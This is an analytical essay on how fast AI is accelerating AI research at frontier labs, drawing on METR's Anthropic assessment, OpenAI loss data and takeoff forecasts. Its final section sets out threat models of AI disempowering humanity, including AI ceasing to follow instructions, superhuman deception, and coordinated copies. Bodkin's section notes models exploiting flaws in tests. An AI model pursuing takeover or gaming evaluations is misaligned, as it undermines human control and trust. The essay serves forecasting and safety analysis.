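Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a check on that forecast. The company rates its research tasks on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

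In August 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was working at level 4 on about 26% of the company's AI research and development. Chan and colleagues note that the share had been 1% five months earlier. None of the work had reached level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude chose the level of AI involvement. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to judge how much of the work Claude did. In more than 90% of the work, the rating was at least the level where AI collaborates with people.

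The forecast of 20% by the end of 2026 looks about right if level 4 counts as automation, but far too high if automation means no supervision is needed, since the share at level 5 was zero. The forecast was about what AI *could* do, though, and Claude may have been able to lead more work than staff had given it.

The forecast was less accurate on the path to 20%. Anthropic's share was under 1% in February 2026, when the re-run put AI past 10%, but it then took only about five months to reach 20%. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 20% requires 100 times as much effective compute, which would take almost two years at 12-fold annual growth. One possible reason for the faster rise is that a lot of work was already just below level 4, so a modest improvement in Claude, or in how much staff trusted it, moved much of that work up to level 4 at once.

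OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday measures how long agents run, not how many experiments succeed or how much the models improve, as Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that an agent can work through the night. A single agent that never stopped would count as three workdays a day.

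OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents' results were still very uneven in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

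### Why busier researchers may not mean faster progress

A researcher who produces twice as much code doesn't necessarily make twice as many discoveries. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers from the increase in their code output. This is difficult because they also do other work. If they used to spend half their time programming, and each piece of useful code still needs as much planning and checking as before, then even if AI wrote code instantly, they could at most double their useful output by spending all their time on the other half of the job. They could produce far more code than that, but only by writing code that matters less.

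OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own figures. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still choose what to work on and which results to pursue.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Anthropic's 26% figure is not a sign that an intelligence explosion is close. He argues that many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to define as a task, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task anyone could specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

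AI research may suffer less from these problems than other work, because a company can train a model with a new method and measure whether the model improves. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI companies care mainly about whether a method works, and much less about theory. AI that persistently tries ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore be very useful to them even if it asks no deep questions. This is a good answer to the worry about hard-to-define work, but only where quick experiments reliably show what will help the largest models.

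Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also unreliable. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's studies had shown that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed software developers down, while later ones seem to speed them up.

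### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A better test is whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

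METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

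METR offered two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them hides some real acceleration.

Unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see it that way. The acceleration surprised even people who take rapid takeoff seriously. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

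The benchmark data can't support a very precise conclusion, and outsiders can't check most of the other evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that important evidence had been redacted, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

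An earlier statement by Anthropic shows that the details a company leaves out can change how readers understand its claims. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

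A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

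In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It attributed the change to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

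### Is AI the cause?

Anthropic was also buying chips and hiring people throughout this period. Those investments were already growing between March 2024 and October 2025 and helped produce the earlier pace, so they could explain a doubled pace only if they grew faster than before.

Outside observers suspected that Anthropic might have used more compute to train Mythos than the trend would suggest, because Mythos seemed to belong to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress would later return to its usual rate. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and, as Lorica reports, was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration.

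METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes played a larger role in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. If the guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution, rather than twice that pace. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are mostly redacted, so that estimate is much less certain than the doubling.

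Research can accelerate without help from AI when people find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Most of METR's comparison period comes after that change, so the doubling is relative to an already fast pace. Epoch AI also warned that AI may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's conclusion has the same limitation.

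### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, calculates the increase by assuming that software and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and that computing power still does. To raise the total from two units to four, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast as before.

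If labour and chips for experiments are equally important to software research, and the number of chips grows as before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times as much labour. The table uses the same calculation for other estimates of the speed-up, on the assumption that AI caused all of it.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour needed |
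|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Allowing for other causes of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that a doubling in the pace of progress corresponds to a speed-up from AI of 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. She stresses that 10 means everyone doing everything ten times as fast, not ten times as many people. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but surveys of this kind have been unreliable, and Cotra's calculation depends heavily on giving labour and chips equal weight.

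These numbers are higher than Davidson's 2023 model would predict. With 26% of research tasks automated, his formula multiplies research effort by 1.35 to 2.5. After his penalty for researchers working in parallel, software would improve 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast. METR's central estimate implies that it improves about 3 times as fast, or about 2.6 times if AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration. Under Davidson's formula, AI would have to automate between 36% and 74% of the tasks for software to improve 2.6 times as fast.

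Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as automation. Davidson's formula doesn't count AI's help with tasks that a person still leads, but at Anthropic AI was collaborating on most of the remaining work. The true speed-up may also be smaller than METR's central estimate. If it is a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, the implied pace of software progress is within the model's range.

Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 is relative to the pace of 2020 to 2024. If software is already improving two to three times as fast as it did then, full automation would speed it up by a further factor of only about three or four. Even that is a little too high, because METR's comparison starts later, when progress had already sped up.

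### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a separate measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token after pretraining, and its natural logarithm is called the loss. A model with a loss of 0.99 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped developers would use the measure to agree on safety standards. The main values were 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further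 transformative abilities at around 0.7.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Standard scaling laws imply a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

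Sevenfold is nevertheless a poor estimate of how much AI has accelerated research. Larger training runs and better data can lower the loss as well as better algorithms, and there are few models after the February break. The earlier rate was also unusually low. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o, which came out more than a year after GPT-4, so pretraining had hardly improved in that time.

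OpenAI was making progress in other ways. Its reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. The whole difference came from training after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this comparison in December to argue that loss alone is a poor basis for limiting AI. He also published Anthropic's losses, but they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code.

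OpenAI's record partly supports METR's finding, because it shows that something changed at a second company in early 2026. It provides much less evidence that AI caused the change.

### Is the feedback loop too weak?

In September 2026, about six weeks before METR published its findings, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a detailed case against one. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself and expected very rapid progress, but he calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

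Naam argued that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, and that gains in progress are much smaller than the impressive figures for AI use suggest. He added that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data available at the time. He admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

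The later evidence counts most against Naam's claim about acceleration. He was right that acceleration was hard to see in public models, but it is much clearer in internal ones. His point about resources has held up better. Like Naam, Cotra thinks AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain a given pace of progress, though she expects it to grow fast enough for progress to accelerate further.

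METR's figures also allow a rough test of Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. At the top of his range, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements a fifth as large. Those lead to others a fifth as large again, so the total is 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + ..., or 1.25 times the original improvement. At the bottom of his range, a tenth, the total is 1.11 times. A loop this weak should eventually make progress 11% to 25% faster than it would be without AI's help.

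If AI has raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, it has made progress about 67% faster. Maintaining that speedup would require a loop strength of 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but well below 1, the level at which the loop would sustain itself. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share for AI, the strength would be only 0.23, close to the top of Naam's range. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation from staff reports suggested a strength of about 0.6.

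This test assumes that the new pace is steady, but a single year's average would also fit a pace that is slowing or still rising. When a company first hands a large share of its research to AI, progress can speed up for a while even if the loop is weak, then slow as the easier discoveries run out. The pace could also still be rising, because the share of Anthropic's work led by AI went from 1% to 26% within the period that METR measured, and models trained with that help may not have appeared yet.

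## What do models of coding skill and research judgement predict?

Anthropic's figure of 26% doesn't distinguish between writing code and deciding what to research. A company whose AI writes all the code still has to wait for its researchers to think of good experiments, but it may not need the researchers if the AI can also choose the experiments. Some forecasters have therefore replaced the percentage of tasks automated with two abilities, coding and research taste. Coding includes setting up and running experiments. Research taste is the judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from the results.

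Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding first. There is more code to learn from, and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast has four milestones. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for a researcher's whole job. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and a typical researcher at the company. Superintelligence meets a similar standard for every cognitive task.

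For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take without help from AI or any increase in training compute. They then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from AI, which grew during the step.

| Milestone | Speed-up in software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
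| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

For example, 19 years of human progress takes about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 times during that step, and the forecast's two median dates are four months apart.

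The human-only times were mostly guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have excellent research taste, so the first step would take no time. They gave a 25% chance that developers would need only new training tasks, which people could build in about two years. In the remaining cases, either the training would need much more compute or researchers would first have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from less data. Either would take people about five years.

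The forecast's median dates are a few months apart, but its ranges are very wide. The 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

### How the AI Futures Model works

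In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a replacement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It divides the future into three stages, in which AI takes over coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers.

The milestones also changed. The first is now an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to work 30 times as fast. A SAR must match the best human researcher's taste and make all human researchers obsolete. The model also adds Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

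The model starts with a company's staff and computing power. It divides the computing power in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. AI's abilities depend on effective compute, as in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and reaches 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. The model combines AI and human work across these tasks with an elasticity of substitution of only one third, so the tasks that AI can't do severely limit total coding labour. It then takes the square root of that total to account for the inefficiency of working in parallel.

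The company needs both code and chips to run experiments:

experiment throughput = [a × chips^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × coders^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here "chips" means computing power for experiments, "coders" means total coding labour, and *a* is the weight of chips. The central value of ρ is −0.155, which makes σ about 0.87, within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson proposed in reply to the argument about chip shortages.

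Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. The best in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. AI's research taste improves by a fixed number of standard deviations with every tenfold increase in effective compute.

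AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain. This average hardly changes at first, because AI replaces only the weakest researchers. Once AI has better taste than all of them, the company's taste improves as fast as AI's.

The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput to get research effort, which improves software according to Jones's growth law. Better software raises effective compute. This improves AI's coding skill and taste, and the cycle repeats.

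### What changed from Davidson's model?

Like Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, the AI Futures Model uses effective compute, the bottleneck formula and the growth law. But Davidson estimated the compute needed for AGI partly from comparisons with brains, while the AI Futures Project used benchmark trends to estimate how much an Automated Coder would need. Davidson also modelled chip research and the wider economy. In the AI Futures Model, chip supply follows a fixed forecast and AI speeds up only software research.

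Better taste can also speed up research beyond the limit that scarce chips impose on coding labour. Unlimited coding labour would make research only 2 to about 200 times as fast (the model's 90% interval). Better taste multiplies that speedup, so a company with a fixed number of chips can keep learning more from each experiment until taste approaches its own limit.

Whether taste alone can sustain acceleration depends on a comparison much like the one between λ and β. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies taste by 2^*m* and makes further improvement 2^β times as hard. If coding and chips stay fixed, the time it takes for the speed-up in research to double changes by this factor with each doubling:

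2^(β/*m* − 1)

With Lifland's median settings, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The ratio *m*/β, which plays the same role here as r, is 0.79. But *m* is greater than β in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as sharp as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

AI can still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power when research taste alone isn't enough. In the median simulation with Lifland's settings, going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence takes five years. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. Lifland shortened his estimate partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

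The evidence on taste is thin. The authors checked part of the formula for taste with a survey of only 12 people, and nobody knows whether it holds far beyond the human range. The formula implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. One commenter on the model argued that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as research moves to new questions. If so, a shortage of chips would also limit taste, and better taste would help much less in getting past the ceiling.

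### Dates that kept moving

With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than a comparable version of the AI 2027 model. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. The older model left out diminishing returns and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress of the group, predicted an Automated Coder in 2030 and a SAR in 2031.

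These dates depended heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Lifland guessed that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about 125 years of human work, and Kokotajlo guessed three years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder. METR's alternative model treats coding and taste as one ability. This avoids having to measure taste, but the model can't forecast what happens after AI has better taste than any person.

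By April 2026, AI coding had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also reduced the horizon he required from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If engineers went from working 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI to twice as fast, the next doubling would make them three times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of the model then gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

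Until then, AI 2027's timeline had looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

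The update also compared this figure with AI 2027. The group's reconstruction of that scenario reaches 1.7 in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Actual progress was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, although it had been behind on the scenario's other numbers.

All of the update's authors now expect a SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to forecast the date of a SAR:

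| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
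| Extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least convincing because it relies on only the few simulations that reach 1.7, which have the fastest settings. When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the remaining simulations. Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. Dates based on the staff reports may be too early if people overestimate how much AI helps them.

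The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress has doubled but AI caused only half of the increase, AI's contribution is 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.3. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for overall progress and the same 80% share, AI's contribution is about 1.2.

Lifland and colleagues considered whether their model's settings or its structure was wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned AI coding shortly before full automation. The December 2025 model had sharply reduced the effect of AI before full automation, and METR's findings suggest that the reduction was too large. Another clue is that in a typical simulation that did reach 1.7, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is higher than their simple extrapolation of taste assumed.

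Kokotajlo's expected date for a SAR moved from 2031 to 2027 in less than a year, so forecasts to the nearest month deserve little trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the date should move earlier but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report, and thought they should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described how fast the two companies were moving.

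### If judging real value is harder

A week after the update, Ron Bodkin published a variant of its model in *AI Takeoff* (2026). The variant splits research taste into transfer and validity. In this version, researchers test ideas in small experiments and then try the best one at full scale. *Transfer* is the share of the small-scale gain that remains at full scale. *Validity* is how well the measured gain corresponds to what the researchers want, such as a more useful or inventive model.

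AI can practise predicting whether results transfer to larger experiments, because running the larger experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right. It gets much poorer feedback on its judgements of a test's validity. A model can score well by exploiting flaws in the test, and its real value may become clear only after people have used it for some time.

Bodkin assumes that AI's judgement of transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the rate the AI Futures Project uses for taste as a whole. His baseline for validity is half a standard deviation a year. At those rates, going from a median researcher's judgement to that of the best in a thousand takes about one year of such progress for transfer and about six for validity.

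Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, and in February 2029 if judgement of validity improves at the slower rate. The delay is only 20 months because gains in the rest of the research process keep compounding.

Bodkin assumes the rate of half a standard deviation, and the result mainly shows how much depends on that assumption. The recent evidence can't settle whether the rate is right, because METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, where feedback is good. That finding is consistent with rapid improvement in transfer but is weak evidence about validity. Validity could improve faster than Bodkin assumes, because developers can learn from how customers use their models, though this feedback takes longer to arrive than the result of an experiment.

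### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought AI would then match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

He cited the reports from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic, but progress in mathematics had affected him most. He recalled that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries.

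Ord pointed out that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. If AI research also consists largely of well-defined problems, AI may need less research taste to transform the field than the AI Futures Model assumes.

Patel's example is the transformer. Before its publication in 2017, researchers had found that attention, its central mechanism, helped models pass information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless AI that knew the whole literature might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

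Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so an AI limited to small experiments might have invented it but undervalued it. Patel's essay isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project's forecast, since Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay.

Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but both thought the risk was high enough that the world needed a plan.

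## Could AI overthrow humanity within a year of matching expert researchers?

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about when AI will surpass human experts. Davidson's 2023 forecast extends to AI that could easily overthrow humanity, and it has five steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI becomes as good as experts at AI research | The forecast assumes it |
| The company that owns the AI runs a vast workforce of copies | Counts of chips and of the computation each copy needs |
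| The copies improve software very quickly | Simulations, with many guessed inputs |
| The improved AI is superintelligent | Extrapolation from exam scores and professional rankings |
| AI at that level could easily overthrow humanity | Davidson's judgement |

AI has probably not matched expert researchers yet. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

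The takeoff models don't estimate when AI could overthrow humanity. Davidson thought it plausible that abilities his model can't predict, such as superhuman persuasion or deception, would improve along with those it can. That is a reason to expect AI to reach a dangerous level at some point in the simulation, but it doesn't show when.

Davidson and Houlden's later simulation gives some idea of how confident someone would have to be about the last two steps. In 56% of its runs, at least three years of progress fit into the first year after AI took over the research. If overthrowing humanity requires at least that much progress, the forecast is more likely than not only if the AI in those runs has about a 90% chance of being able to do it. If it requires ten years of progress, the forecast has at most a 17% chance of being right. These figures are probably a little low because the simulation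 holds the number of chips fixed. They also don't apply if AI could overthrow humanity with much less than three years of further progress, and both Davidson and Karnofsky have given reasons to think it might.

### Would human-level AI be enough?

Davidson thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity. That work includes planning wars, designing weapons, running companies and writing laws, so such AI would have every skill that people use to hold power over one another. It would also be available in enormous numbers.

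Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can overthrow humanity. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives two reasons for such a high threshold. Developers will train AI to do valuable work but, except perhaps in the military, not to seize power. People will also reorganise their work to make AI more useful, and Davidson hopes they will add protections against a takeover as they do so.

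His starting point is narrower than the ability to do 85% of all tasks, since an AI could match experts at AI research while remaining poor at negotiation or engineering. Broadening its skills would therefore take up some of the year. This could take longer than the software simulations suggest, because many other skills offer slower feedback than AI research, where a quick experiment can test a new training method.

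It also matters whether AI *could* replace people or already has. If AI were running the armies, power stations and government offices, it could take control by ceasing to follow instructions. An AI with the same abilities but none of those positions would first have to get them from the people who hold them. Davidson's threshold refers to AI that could replace people but hasn't yet, so "very likely" is a stronger claim than it may seem.

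Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs might be numerous enough to defeat humanity without being any more intelligent than people. If AIs had human-like skills, wanted to disempower humanity and had a population about as large as ours, he wrote, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

The models can estimate the size of an AI population, but not superhuman persuasion. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a company starts with 30,000 AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 900,000 people, which is far short of Karnofsky's condition. After the 4.4 years of progress in the median run, they would do as much as about 320 million people. After a million-fold gain in effective compute, the figure would be 3.6 billion, a little under half the world's population,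 all at a single company. By then each AI would also be superintelligent, far better than the best human experts.

Small groups have often governed much larger populations, so AIs would not necessarily take control just by outnumbering people. They would also run in data centres that people built and can disconnect. But copies of one model might cooperate much more closely than billions of people ever have. Karnofsky's argument makes it harder to dismiss the last step by doubting superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a large population of AIs could gain control of the physical world.

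### Factories, energy and experiments

An AI can't produce electricity, machines or soldiers by thinking alone. If it disabled human industry before it had robots to replace the workers, it would cut off its own electricity and spare parts. Developing new technology also requires physical experiments, and a chemical reaction or an engine test takes just as long however fast the AI thinks.

The need for physical industry also affects who would hold power. If software improvements alone drove an intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect it to begin in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If AI also had to design better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If the explosion also required robots and new factories, countries with strong industry, such as China, would probably be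 heavily involved. The more physical industry a takeover requires, the more people and governments could obstruct it.

The main reply is that physical production could also speed up enormously. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Robots that can build robots would let production grow exponentially. Shortages of raw materials might slow this, but Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

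In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson estimated that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories using today's physical technology could then double in number about once a year, and much more advanced technology might eventually allow doublings in days or weeks.

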